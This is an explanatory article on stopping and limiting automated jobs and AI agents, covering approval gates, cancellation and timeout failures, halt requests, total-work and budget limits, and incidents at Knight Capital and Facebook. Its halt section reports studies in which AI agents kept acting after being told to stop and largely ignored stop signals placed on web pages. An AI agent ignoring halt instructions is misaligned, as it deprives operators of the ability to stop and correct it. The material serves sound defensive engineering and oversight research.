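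On customer-service tasks from an independent benchmark, the models mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. None of the 71 sets of requests that included a consequential action also included a harmless lookup, but GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 sets. When Khan chose tasks that called for two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying colleagues, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs.

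The risk depends heavily on the task. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the rates measured on it may not apply to newer models. Khan found 13 public bug reports of related failures, but none describes a parallel action that took effect while somebody was deciding. Such cases may be rare, or users may not have noticed them.

### Late effects after cancellation and timeout

Cancellation failed under some conditions in all six frameworks. In the five Python frameworks, it failed when a tool ran on a separate thread. The framework reported the run as cancelled, but the thread continued and its action took effect. Tools written in a style that Python can interrupt cancelled cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. In JavaScript, even the equivalent code ran to completion.

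Whether a cancel button works may therefore depend on how a programmer wrote the tool, which the operator can't see. The frameworks can't easily fix this by killing the thread, because that could leave changes half-finished, which is why Java's developers abandoned the practice.

Time limits produced more varied results. LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program. With both frameworks, an action took effect after that program had reported a timeout. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline and reported the timeout only once the action was complete. OpenAI's framework doesn't allow its built-in time limit to be attached to a tool that it can't interrupt, which seems the best approach because it keeps people from relying on a limit that doesn't work.

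Both versions of LangGraph also repeated actions. When a paused step resumes, LangGraph runs it again from the beginning, so a payment made just before the approval request would go out twice. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour. Three other frameworks avoided repeating actions by keeping a record of completed work.

Khan also tested Temporal, a system designed to resume long-running jobs after a crash. Its record of completed steps prevented repeated actions, but a parallel action still took effect while the workflow was waiting for approval. Temporal's documentation doesn't suggest that the rest of the workflow will pause, so Khan doesn't count this as a failure to work as documented. The test does show that a system can recover reliably from a crash without being able to pause reliably.

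### The repair and its condition

Khan argues that a framework has three choices when an approval and another action run in parallel. It can make the other action wait its turn, which is slower. It can let the action take effect during the pause for approval. Or it can send every action to a gate that checks whether the run has permission to continue.

Khan built such a gate, called SoundGate, as a separate program outside the framework. Before a tool does anything consequential, it sends SoundGate the number of the run and a number for the action. SoundGate holds the action if it needs approval, refuses it permanently after a rejection, and refuses a second request with the same numbers. After somebody cancels a run, SoundGate refuses every later request from it, so a leftover thread can keep calculating but can't send the email.

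In Khan's tests, SoundGate blocked every failure found in the six frameworks. In the runs with live models, no actions took effect during the pause, compared with 215 without the gate. In 20 customer-service tasks with automatic approval, SoundGate allowed all 20 legitimate changes that the agent requested, typically delaying each by about a thousandth of a second.

All of this depends on every action passing through the gate. The Python code that connects a tool to SoundGate is only 22 lines long, but a company has to find every tool that needs it. If the company misses one, that tool will keep acting during a pause.

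If someone forgets to connect a tool to SoundGate, the operating system can make the mistake less dangerous by letting tools contact only the gate. The tool then produces an error the first time it tries to send something over the network, and somebody can fix it. Without this restriction, the mistake might stay hidden until the tool did harm. Blocking the network doesn't cover files or memory that the tool shares with other programs, so those need their own restrictions.

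If the gate fails, every action that needs its approval has to wait. The gate can't reverse an action it has let through, and an action with several stages needs a separate decision at each stage. For example, if a company approves reserving money for a payment but later rejects the charge, the money stays reserved until somebody releases it.

Khan also developed the recommended gate, so other researchers should repeat the work before anyone treats the repair as proven. The framework tests should be easy to repeat because they are small and need no AI model. They apply only to particular versions, and the frameworks' developers may have changed some of the behaviour since.

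### Forced halts and requested halts

SoundGate stops the agent's actions by force, so an email it blocks doesn't go out, whatever the agent does next. Another approach is to send the agent a message asking it to stop. Researchers have long studied how to design agents that accept being switched off, but an operator needs to know how often existing agents comply.

Munirathinam gave agents a routine task, checking a server's disk space, memory and workload, and after their first or second command told them to halt. Agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in 0 of 40 trials and ran about two and a half more commands on average. None of them acknowledged the halt message when it appeared in a command's output. All 20 that received it in the conversation acknowledged it but still finished the task. On the same task, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials.

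The same two OpenAI models were much more likely to comply with a notice telling them not to start, withdrawing in 35 of 40 trials. A test of whether an agent will stay out of a system is therefore weak evidence of whether it will leave when told to.

Munirathinam also compared requested and forced halts with six models on a simulated task. To force a halt, the software running the agent checked every tool result for the stop message and ended the run when the message appeared.

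| | Requested halt | Forced halt |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that stopped | 28 of 120 (23%) | 120 of 120 |
| Further actions after the message | 195 | 0 |

The perfect score follows from the design, since the model never gets another turn. The forced halt also caused no false trips in 60 runs without a stop message. But it works only on agents that run inside that software, and only once the message reaches the software. If the agent is waiting for a tool that takes an hour, the message may arrive an hour late. An operator who needs to stop the agent sooner has to kill the process or cut off the agent's access.

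A website owner usually has no control over the software that runs a visiting agent. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether a signal on a web page could stop agents that were carrying out harmful tasks. They placed it where every agent that had not already refused the task would see it. Averaged across models and set-ups, the four kinds of signal stopped between 4% and 47% of those agents before they did anything harmful. The most effective combination of signal, model and set-up stopped 98%, but the average for one model, Gemma 4, was 9%. The rates would probably be lower on real websites, where an agent might never open the page with the signal.

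The signals also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. An agent running on GPT-5.2 completed 79% of its harmless tasks with no signal, but only 1% to 48% with one of the four signals, depending on the signal. The signal that left it at 48% also stopped the fewest harmful agents. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small differences between the figures mean little.

Even if each agent usually obeys a stop command, a company running many agents can't count on all of them stopping. If each agent obeys 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that ten agents all stop is only about 11%. At 99%, a company with 200 agents should still expect two to keep running, on average.

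A request to stop is still useful because it lets the agent finish cleanly and report what it has done. The operator can combine the two methods by closing the gate first, so the agent can't change anything more, and then asking it for a report. If the agent ignores the request, it can waste computing time but can't send another email. Website owners can do something similar by refusing an agent's requests at their own server, regardless of how the agent interprets a notice on the page.

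### A stop must not rely on what it stops

Many stops depend on the system they are supposed to stop. For example, an engineer might stop a faulty account job by changing an entry in the customer database. If the job has taken all the available database connections, she can't log in to make the change. Reserving one connection for administrators would solve this.

A job's abort threshold should be stored where the job can read it but not change it. If the job has permission to edit the file that contains the threshold, a bug might raise the limit from 500 to 5,000.

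A stop can rarely be completely independent of the work it controls. SoundGate runs separately from the agent framework, but it relies on the program to give each action a number. If the program gives a repeated payment a new number, SoundGate will treat it as a new payment and may release it again. The company has to check that a step keeps the same number when it runs twice.

A separate stop can also have faults of its own. Facebook (2021) reports that on 4 October 2021, engineers doing routine maintenance issued a command to check the capacity of its backbone, the network that connects its data centres. The command accidentally disconnected all the data centres. A tool that audits such commands should have blocked it, but a bug in the tool let it through.

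The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022). The company would not add anything to its published account when *Communications of the ACM* asked for details of the audit tool, so outsiders don't know what the bug was or whether a test could have found it.

The audit tool ran its check before the start, so it had only one chance to work. A second limit, in the network equipment, could have prevented more than, say, a tenth of the backbone from being disconnected at once. That limit would not have depended on the audit tool, although the two would have needed different software to avoid sharing a bug.

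An automatic stop made a Facebook outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which direct other computers to its services, withdrew their addresses from the internet when they could no longer reach the data centres. This rule is sensible when one location loses its connection, because servers elsewhere can take over. But every location lost its connection at once, so all the servers withdrew, and nobody could find Facebook even though the DNS servers were still working. A rule that kept the last few servers online might have avoided this, but the servers would have needed a way to check how many others had already withdrawn.

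The engineers' repair tools also depended on the network that had failed. The company explained, in a passage quoted on the mailing list of the network operators' group NANOG, that the loss of DNS had broken many of the internal tools it would normally use to investigate and fix an outage. Its "out-of-band" network, a separate route for reaching equipment when the main one fails, was down too. The member who quoted the passage asked whether that network had also depended on DNS, which would have made it likely to fail when it was needed.

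The company with the account job could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If its engineers store the instructions for revoking the job's password in a system that checks their logins against the customer database, a job that blocks the database will also lock them out of the instructions. They need a copy of the instructions and a way to log in that don't depend on the database.

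## Limits on total work: what is counted, and when

A total-work limit caps how much a process may do in total, whether that is records deleted, money spent or steps taken. Wherever the company puts the stop for its account job, the stop compares a count with such a limit. So far that count has been the number of accounts closed in a night.

### Total, rate and proportional limits

A rate limit caps the work done in a given time, such as 50 closures a minute. A proportional limit caps the share of a group that the system can act on, such as 5% of the accounts in any one region.

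Suppose a larger company runs the same kind of job on two million accounts and closes about 400 on a normal night. It has all three limits, and each catches a fault that the other two miss.

| Fault | Total: 800 a night | Rate: 50 a minute | Proportional: 5% of any region |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job closes four accounts a minute for eight hours, across all regions | Stops it after 800 closures | Misses it | Misses it |
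| The job makes all 400 of the night's closures in ten seconds and overloads the database | Misses it | Stops it after 50 closures | Misses it |
| The job closes 270 of the 300 accounts in one small region, at one a minute | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it after 15 closures |

Without the total-work limit, the first fault would close 1,920 accounts. The third fault affects about 0.01% of the company's accounts, so the proportional limit catches it only because the company measures each region separately.

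A rate limit mainly gives staff time to notice a fault. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes limits that Google places on its own automation. One example, which combines a rate with a proportion, allows tools to retire at most 1% of a data centre's load balancers (the machines that spread incoming traffic) in any hour. A faulty script would still retire them all if nobody noticed, but it would need about 100 hours, so staff would have four days to notice.

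Proportional limits can similarly fail to cap total work. A job allowed to close 5% of the remaining accounts each night can close more than half of the original accounts in 14 nights without exceeding its limit.

### When most of the machines look broken

Proportional limits are particularly useful for automatic repair, because a faulty detector can make healthy machines look broken. In Kubernetes, each computer, or node, sends heartbeats, and a controller moves programs away from nodes whose heartbeats stop for too long. The documentation page *Nodes* gives the default limits. The controller normally clears at most one node every ten seconds. If at least 55% of the nodes in a zone (usually a separate site) look unhealthy, it slows to one every 100 seconds, or stops if the cluster has 50 nodes or fewer. If every node in every zone looks unhealthy, the controller treats this as a connection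 problem and moves nothing.

Cluster API, a tool that creates and replaces the machines in such clusters, has a similar limit. *Configure a MachineHealthCheck*, written for version 1.10 of the tool, gives an example with 25 machines and a limit of 40%. If 10 machines look broken, the tool replaces them, but if 11 do, it replaces none.

Although 11 broken machines would be a bigger problem than 10, a report of 11 out of 25 is far more likely to come from a lost connection or a badly written health check than from 11 real failures. If each machine has a 1% chance of being broken at any moment, independently of the others, the chance that at least 11 are broken at once is about 4 in 10 quadrillion. A faulty report is far more likely than that even if it occurs only once in several years, and replacing 11 healthy machines because of it would cause a real outage.

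Real failures can share a cause too, such as a power cut, and then the limit blocks repairs when the cluster most needs them. Kubernetes makes an exception when a whole zone stops sending heartbeats but other zones still have healthy nodes. The controller then moves programs at the normal rate, because the point of having several zones is to survive the loss of one. Heartbeats from the other zones are also some evidence that the controller's own connection works.

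Percentage limits behave oddly in small groups. Cluster API rounds down, so a 40% limit allows two broken machines out of six but none out of two. In a group of two, it would therefore never replace a machine that failed its health check.

A limit can also trip too late to stop actions that have already been ordered. Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes generally cancels moving programs off unreachable nodes once 55% of a zone's nodes are unreachable. AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections* reports that in tests the system occasionally moved the programs of exactly one node anyway. The controller had marked that node for clearing before the share reached 55% and did not remove the mark afterwards.

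### How Knight Capital lost its limit

In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a total-work limit in its software had stopped working. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock markets, described what happened in its October 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

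Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old part of the router, Power Peg, had a function that counted how many shares it had traded for each customer order. Power Peg stopped sending smaller orders once it had filled the customer's order.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function earlier in the program and did not retest Power Peg. This was like moving the line that counts closures in the account job to before the loop. The job would still run, but the count would no longer rise as it closed accounts.

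Seven years later, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. On 1 August 2012, orders carrying the flag reached that server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had traded. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass that information to the router.

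The router had received 212 small customer orders. In about 45 minutes, it made over 4 million trades, roughly 19,000 for each order, in 154 stocks and covering more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight had limits, but nothing connected them to the router. The account that collected many of the unwanted trades had a position limit of $2 million. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed that amount in the first second. Knight had no firm-wide limit that would automatically block new orders. Its main monitoring tool relied on people to watch it, and they had to know the limits because the tool did not display them or raise alerts. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy.

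An automatic link between the $2 million limit and the router would probably have prevented most of the loss. It would have needed to be fast, because a check once a minute could still have let through about $148 million of unwanted positions.

The SEC also faults Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That comparison would have allowed a much tighter limit than a cap on the router's overall speed. SMARS normally handled 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares, so a speed cap would have needed room for busy days. A limit on each customer order needs no such room, because the router should never buy 600 shares to fill an order for 500.

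Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation, and the SEC says such a check could have prevented the incident. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. While the orders were still going out, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, and Power Peg started on those too.

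Knight had reviewed its controls the year before. It largely confirmed that the existing controls worked as intended, and did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

### How counters go wrong

A counter in a program's memory usually returns to zero when the program restarts. If the account job crashes after 700 closures and the scheduler restarts it, the job can close another 800. The company should store the count in the database under the date of the run, so that every attempt that night adds to the same total.

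Retry counts can also reset. Cluster API can cap the number of times it replaces a machine whose replacements keep failing, but by default it treats a failure more than an hour after the last replacement as a new problem and restarts the count. A machine that breaks every 61 minutes would stay within a cap of five retries and still go through more than 20 replacements a day. If the user sets no cap, the tool retries forever. A daily limit on replacements would cover both cases.

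Counting each worker's actions separately fails when the harm depends on their combined total. If 200 copies of the account job each stop at 800, together they can close 160,000 accounts. Giving each copy a limit of four would keep the total to 800, but a copy that received five dormant accounts would stop unnecessarily while others had nothing to do.

Google avoids this problem by having its tools ask a central service for permission before they act. The service records each approval, so it can apply one limit to the work of many tools. Perot and Schulman say it has prevented many outages since 2009, though they give no figures.

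A shared counter covers only the work that goes through it. Kubernetes lets a company limit how many copies of a program may be out of action at once, and requests to "evict" a copy count against that limit. ahmet.im's *kubernetes evictions*, a technical blog post, points out that an update to a new version of the program deletes the old copies directly and ignores the limit. Updates have a separate limit, and an engineer who has set only the first may believe that it covers updates too.

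It also matters whether the limit counts attempts or confirmed closures. If a busy database rejects nine closure requests out of ten and the job keeps trying, a counter of attempts reaches 800 and trips falsely when the job has closed only 80 accounts. A counter of confirmed closures reads too low if the database closes an account but its reply gets lost. A limit on harm is safer if it counts an unclear outcome as a completed one until somebody has checked.

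Attempts are the right unit to count when the attempt itself does the damage, as when a company pays for every request to an AI model whether or not the answer is useful. But a count of attempts can greatly understate the work done. A database command that closes 700 accounts counts as one command, and a count of Knight's customer orders would have shown an unremarkable 212.

A limit on a program's work can miss work that the program hands to another program. An AI agent limited to 100 steps might start ten helper agents, each with 100 steps of its own. *Concordat*, a software library for building agents, prevents this. According to *Concordat* (2026), a helper's budget is deducted from its parent's, so the two can't both use the same portion. If the parent's budget for a resource is limited, the helper's must be too.

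Version 0.0.3 of the library accepted negative amounts, so a parent agent with 50 steps left could give a helper minus 100 and finish with 150. It also let an agent keep running after it had used up its dollar budget. The developers fixed both faults in the next version. The library still has no prices for AI models, so the company's own program has to report the dollars spent. If it doesn't, the dollar count stays at zero and the limit never trips.

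*Agent libOS* (2026) instead describes counting each action against the budget of the program that took it and of every program above it in the chain. Splitting the budget is simpler, but it can leave unused budget with a helper that doesn't need it. Counting against the whole chain lets the helpers draw on one pool, but it requires updating several counts for every action.

### The overshoot

A correct count can still arrive too late. Suppose 200 workers each take one action a second, and a central counter collects their totals every 30 seconds. If they reach the limit just after an update, nothing stops them until the next one. With $N$ workers, $r$ actions per worker per second and $T$ seconds between updates, the overshoot is at most

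$$N \times r \times T = 200 \times 1 \times 30 = 6{,}000$$

further actions. If the limit is equally likely to fall at any point between two updates, the average is 3,000. The time it takes for the order to reach the workers comes on top. Five seconds would add another 1,000 actions.

One remedy is to trigger the stop early, for example at a count of 44,000 if the workers may take 50,000 actions in all. This doesn't work for a limit of 800, because the workers reach it in four seconds and have taken 6,000 actions by the first update. Updating every second would reduce the overshoot to 200, which is still a quarter of the limit.

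Faster updates don't solve the problem completely, because workers can also overshoot if they check the budget before they act and record their spending afterwards. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of AI agents overrunning their budgets, includes an experiment on this fault in which three agents share a budget of 60 units. Each estimates that its next request to an AI model will cost 31. All three check the budget before any of them has recorded its spending, so each finds 60 units available and goes ahead. The three requests cost 69 units in total in a version of the experiment with a larger budget, so here they would overspend by 9.

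### Reserving the budget before acting

The overshoot disappears if each worker must reserve its share of the budget before it acts. The counter checks what is left and subtracts the reservation in a single step that no other worker can interrupt. When the worker finishes, it returns what it did not use.

With a budget of 60 units, the first agent reserves 31, which leaves 29, so the other two have to wait. If its request uses 23, it returns 8, and the budget rises to 37. The second agent can now reserve 31, use 23 and return 8, which leaves 14, too few for the third to start. The agents have used 46 units, and none of them could have pushed the total above 60.

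This works because the counter grants a reservation only if, afterwards,

$$\text{spent} + \text{reserved} \le L$$

where $L$ is the limit. No worker acts without a reservation, so the amount spent can never exceed $L$. The 200 workers with a limit of 800 get exactly 800 reservations of one action each, and the counter refuses the next request. How often anybody reads the total no longer matters.

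The guarantee holds only if each reservation covers the most that an action could use. A worker that reserves 31 units and uses 40 can break the limit. AI model use is measured in tokens, which are word fragments. The number of tokens a request uses depends on the length of the answer, which nobody knows beforehand, so *Agent libOS* reserves the maximum that the request and its answer may take. *Concordat* limits the length of the next answer to the tokens that remain.

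A worker may also crash while it holds a reservation. If the system automatically returns the units after a minute, it may give back budget for an action that did take place. *Agent libOS* returns them only if it is certain that the action never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it counts the full reservation as used. This may use up the budget too early, but it keeps the total within the limit.

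Requesting permission for every action slows the work down, and the counter in this example would have to handle 200 requests a second. Workers can make fewer requests by reserving ten actions at a time. The limit still holds, but workers with nothing left to do may leave some of their reserved actions unused. With a limit of 800, only 80 of the 200 workers would get a batch, so batches need to be smaller when the limit is low.

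### Counting before the job starts

Even an accurate running count lets a faulty job do harm until it reaches the limit. Suppose a job that closes inactive accounts has a limit of 800 closures, and a faulty date test selects 40,000 accounts, all of them active. A running count stops the job after 800 wrong closures. If the job instead lists all the accounts first and compares the length of the list with the limit, it stops before closing any.

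Perot and Schulman describe two mistakes of this kind at Google. In one, an engineer tried to send a single rack of machines for disk erasure from the network that stores copies of content close to users. A bug in the query sent every machine in that network, which slowed responses to users and took two days to clean up by hand. In the other, a script for removing retired switches began to match every load balancer in a group because the data it relied on had changed. The load balancers kept working only because they had received no signal that they were retired.

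The engineer with the single rack knew roughly how many machines to expect. A tool that required that number as input and stopped if the query returned many more would have caught the mistake, even without a fixed limit.

A count like this protects against errors only if the job saves the list it counted and acts only on that list. If it counts the accounts with one query and selects them again with another, the data may change in between, or the two queries may differ.

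Counting the input can also reveal a fault. Some jobs delete every record that is missing from a list of current customers. If half of that list fails to arrive, the job will delete half the customers' records. In *Site Reliability Engineering*, Murphy, Beyer and colleagues (2016) suggest an alert when a configuration file is a certain percentage smaller than its previous version, and advise keeping the old version in use. The same check would work for a customer list.

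Counting the work before a job starts can't detect a job that is the right size but has the wrong target. The list in Atlassian's faulty script, for example, was probably the right length. A count beforehand would not have helped Knight either, because its 212 customer orders were all genuine and the harm came from what the router did with each one.

The check also fails if the work arrives in small pieces. Google once configured a large database cluster to leave the first disk in each machine unused. A year later, an automated process took an unused first disk to mean that a machine held no data, and it wiped the whole cluster, though Google had other copies of the data. If the process examined one machine at a time, a count before each job would have shown a single machine every time. Only a limit on the total across jobs, such as a maximum share of any cluster per day, could have caught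 it.

An AI agent often chooses each step after it has the result of the last one, so there may be no list of steps to count in advance. It needs a running limit, preferably with reservations.

If the job works from a list, the company can lower the running limit to the list's length. If tonight's list contains 412 accounts, the job should stop after closing 412, even though the nightly limit is 800. A 413th closure would mean that a second copy is running or that the job is closing accounts that aren't on its list. Power Peg's original count worked in much the same way, with the size of the customer's order as the limit.

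## What reaching a total-work limit should trigger

When the account job reaches its limit of 800 closures, the company learns that tonight's job is larger than expected, but it can't tell why from the count. The date test may be broken again. Or the company may have run a big promotion two years ago, and hundreds of people who signed up and never came back have just become dormant.

If the job has closed 50 accounts whose owners logged in last week, something is almost certainly wrong, and the company should halt the job immediately. Reaching the total-work limit is usually weaker evidence of a fault, so the response should protect the finished work until somebody has found out why there was so much of it.

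The file-copying program rsync treats these two signals differently. It can delete files from a backup when they no longer exist in the original. According to its manual page, *rsync(1)*, it turns deletion off if it has errors reading the original, because a temporary disk failure could otherwise cause a mass deletion. If it reaches the user's limit on deletions, it skips the remaining deletions and does not undo the earlier ones.

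### Six possible responses

A process that reaches its limit could keep running while the system alerts someone, or it could slow down. It could refuse new work and finish what it has started, or pause, save its state and wait for a person to decide. The harshest responses are to kill it, or to kill it and undo its work.

Suppose an AI agent is rewriting a shop's product catalogue and reaches its limit after $500 of work. Of the last 1,000 such runs, 60 reached the limit. In 18 of those, the agent had a fault, such as rewriting the same pages repeatedly, and in the other 42 the catalogue was just large. A run that reaches the limit therefore has a 30% chance of being faulty. Letting a faulty run continue costs $2,000 in further spending and repairs, and a review costs $50.

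The earlier method for weighing false trips against missed ones also applies here, with pausing as a third option. On average, continuing costs 0.3 × $2,000, or $600, and killing costs 0.7 × $500, or $350, in lost good work. Pausing costs $50 if the reviewer decides correctly and a healthy run can resume where it stopped.

For the other responses, suppose also that the damage from a faulty run builds up evenly over four hours and that a reviewer takes an hour to decide. Finishing the current step does $100 of damage if the run is faulty, undoing the work costs $100, and an incomplete catalogue is worth nothing.

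| Response | Expected cost if a reviewer decides after an hour | Expected cost if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Alert only | $200 | $600 |
| Slow to a quarter of the speed | $88 | $600 |
| Finish the current step, then wait | $80 | $380 |
| Pause and ask | $50 | $350 |
| Kill | $350 | $350 |
| Kill and undo | $450 | $450 |

If the limit only triggers an alert, a faulty run keeps doing damage for an hour until the reviewer decides. Slowing the run reduces that damage, but if nobody responds, it only spreads the same $2,000 over 16 hours. Finishing the current step costs slightly more than pausing here, though it may cost less when a half-finished step would need cleaning up.

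Undoing the work costs an extra $100, and there is only a 30% chance that the run has done any damage. Undoing is therefore worth it only if a faulty run would already have done more than about $333 of damage that undoing would repair. The company can avoid most of the extra cost by pausing first and undoing the work only if the reviewer finds a fault. This approach costs $80 on average.

It also shouldn't rely on being able to undo the changes. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 AI systems that help run computer networks and other IT. None had demonstrated an independently assessed way to reverse its changes, although most only read data and had nothing to reverse.

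### When killing is better than pausing

With these costs, pausing is cheapest when the chance of a fault is between 2.5% and 90%. Below 2.5%, a review costs more than the damage it prevents on average. Above 90%, killing the run loses less than $50 of good work on average, so a $50 review isn't worthwhile. If the system had detected a specific fault and the chance were 95%, killing the run would cost $25 on average.

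Killing the run can also be the better choice at 30% if a pause does harm. If the agent keeps the catalogue locked while it waits, and the shop loses $150 an hour in sales, pausing the run for more than two hours costs more than killing it.

The reviewer may also never come. If the system kills a paused run after a deadline and waiting costs nothing, pausing is no worse than killing the run immediately. If waiting costs $30, a reviewer must turn up more than 10% of the time for the pause to be worthwhile. If the run instead resumes after the deadline, a reviewer must turn up at least 46% of the time.

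The saved state may also be worthless by the time someone reviews it, for example if the agent was working with prices that change every few minutes. Pausing then costs $400, with $50 for the review and $350 for good work the company loses anyway.

All of this assumes the reviewer can recognise a fault. If the reviewer approves half of all faulty runs, the cost of pausing rises to $350, the same as killing. If the reviewer approves every run, it rises to $650, and the company would do better with no limit.

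### What existing tools do at the limit

Makers of widely used tools have chosen very different responses. Microsoft limits deletions in Entra Connect, which copies an organisation's user accounts to Microsoft's cloud. Ethereum, a network of computers that processes payments and runs programs, limits the computing work in each transaction. Its developer guide, *Gas and fees*, explains that this work is measured in units called gas. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a monthly spending cap for some services, including access to its AI models. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* describes a harsher option, a small program that cuts off billing for a whole project once the project has spent its budget.

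| Limit | Finished work | Unfinished work | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| rsync, files deleted | Stays deleted | Skips further deletions but finishes copying | A warning with the number skipped, and an error code |
| Entra Connect, deletions per export | None, as it stops before the first deletion | Waits for an administrator | An email and a log entry |
| Ethereum, gas per transaction | The network reverses it | Does not run | The transaction fails, and the sender still pays |
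| Google Cloud, monthly spending cap | Stays in place | Requests in progress finish, but new ones fail | Emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget |
| Google Cloud, billing cut-off | Google eventually deletes it | All services stop | A budget notification, which triggers the cut-off |

Rsync's deletion limit protects a backup from a fault that lasts one night, but not from one that persists. De Jong (2005) pointed out in *Bug 2408* that a daily job that reaches its limit every time will still delete everything after a few days. If a faulty setting makes all 10,000 files in a backup look unwanted and the limit is 500 a night, the backup will be empty after 20 nights.

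At the time, rsync didn't report that it had reached the limit. Its maintainer added a warning and an error code, but declined to make rsync count the deletions first, because that would be slow for large collections. Korb (2014), in *don't sync if it would result in more than NUM deletions*, suggested starting with a trial run, which deletes nothing, and doing the real sync only if the trial doesn't produce the error code.

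Entra Connect counts deletions before exporting. By default, it stops an export with more than 500, and an administrator can review the list before deciding. According to Microsoft's email, the whole export fails, so harmless changes may have to wait too. rsync keeps copying new files after it stops deleting. Sebastian (2012), a user who tested this, considered it the better behaviour in *Bug 9427*. It probably is better for a backup, because the new files still need protection while somebody investigates the deletions.

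If the deletions are correct, Microsoft tells the administrator to turn the limit off, run the export and turn the limit on again. The export then runs with no limit. If the administrator has checked a list of 620 accounts, it would be safer to set the limit to 620, so that the export stops again if the list has grown since.

A related Microsoft service, which creates and removes user accounts in other applications, quarantines a job when it reaches its deletion limit. An administrator must then allow or reject the deletions. According to Microsoft's *Application provisioning in quarantine status*, if nobody attends to the job, Microsoft sends one email, gradually reduces the job to one run a day, and disables it after four weeks. The deletions therefore never go through without an administrator's approval. The pause can still do harm, because people who have left the organisation may keep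 their access for weeks if the email goes unread.

Ethereum automatically undoes a transaction's work when it runs out of gas. Saving one new number in Ethereum's records takes just over 43,100 gas, including 21,000 to begin the transaction and 22,100 to save the number. With a limit of 40,000, the transaction runs out at the saving step. The network reverses any changes but charges for all 40,000 because its computers have done the work. It can reverse the changes because, as with a database transaction, they are all in one set of records.

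If a transaction runs out of gas, the usual remedy is to retry with a higher limit, as MetaMask's *Why did my transaction fail with an 'Out of Gas' error?* advises. That works when the job was just larger than the sender expected. If the program is stuck in an endless loop, it will use up the higher limit too, and the sender will pay for both attempts.

Google's spending cap is much better suited to an ambiguous signal than its billing cut-off. The cap deletes no data and leaves storage running, so the customer keeps paying for storage. Cutting off billing stops every service in the project, and Google Cloud's *Control resource usage with notifications* says that this eventually deletes all the project's resources. A research team with an unusually large but healthy job could lose its results. The same guide includes a program that shuts down the computers but keeps the stored data.

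Both the cap and the cut-off can act late because cost figures take time to arrive, so Google recommends setting the budget below what the customer can afford. Google's sample cut-off program in Python also starts in simulation mode. Until somebody changes that setting, the program records that it has disabled billing but leaves billing on.

### Turn and spending limits in AI agents

Agent tools often limit spending or the number of turns. In each turn, the AI model produces an output and the software carries out any actions it requests.

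According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, a run in the Agents SDK that exceeds its turn limit ends with an error. OpenAI groups this with failures such as tool errors, but treats a wait for human approval as a pause from which the run should resume. A long run that is working properly therefore gets the same response as one that has failed. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports being unable to retrieve the results of a run that reached its limit, although the agent seemed to have completed some of the work.

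In the JavaScript version of the SDK, a developer can get around this by writing a handler that receives the run's history and output when the run reaches its turn limit. But the developer has to write the handler in advance.

Genkit, another framework for building agents, comes closer to a pause. Its *Agent error handling* says that a run that reaches its turn limit ends as "aborted" and, if the server manages the agent's state, leaves a saved copy of the last good state. A person can resume the run from that copy. The copy contains the conversation up to that point, so returning to it doesn't unsend an email or undo a change to another system.

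Docker uses both approaches in its agent tool. When an agent reaches its iteration limit, the tool prompts the user to decide whether to continue. When it reaches its spending budget, the run ends without a prompt, and the user has to edit the configuration file to raise the budget. The tool reports which budget the agent exceeded and by how much (for example, $0.0312 used of $0.0300). It also records why the run stopped, so that other software doesn't treat an unfinished run as complete.

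Anthropic's agent software likewise stops a run that exceeds its spending limit and returns an error that names the limit. It checks the budget between turns, so a run can overshoot. The limit applies to each call separately, and Anthropic notes that spending from earlier in a resumed session doesn't count. If a developer's program automatically resumes the session after every limit error, a $5 limit allows $50 of spending in ten calls.

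Anthropic also offers a spending cap for sessions that run on its own platform, but a customer can add one only when creating the session. A customer who later becomes worried about a session without a cap must find another way to stop it.

In the independent software library *claude-agent 0.2.25* (docs.rs), an agent that reaches its limit stops by default before its next request to the model. Developers can instead have it continue with a warning or switch to a cheaper model. Switching makes sense if cost is the only concern, but it would be a poor response to a limit on deleted records, because a cheaper model can delete just as many and may make more mistakes.

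### Warn, then pause, then stop

A company can set different responses for different amounts. The catalogue agent could trigger a warning at $400, pause at $500 and stop for good at $2,000.

A warning is most useful when a job grows slowly, and the pause is for jobs that grow too fast for the team to respond. Google's spending cap sends its second email at 80% of the monthly budget. With steady spending in a 30-day month, the team has six days to respond before the cap blocks new requests. If a fault uses up the whole budget in an hour, the team has at most 12 minutes and may well get the warning after the cap has taken effect.

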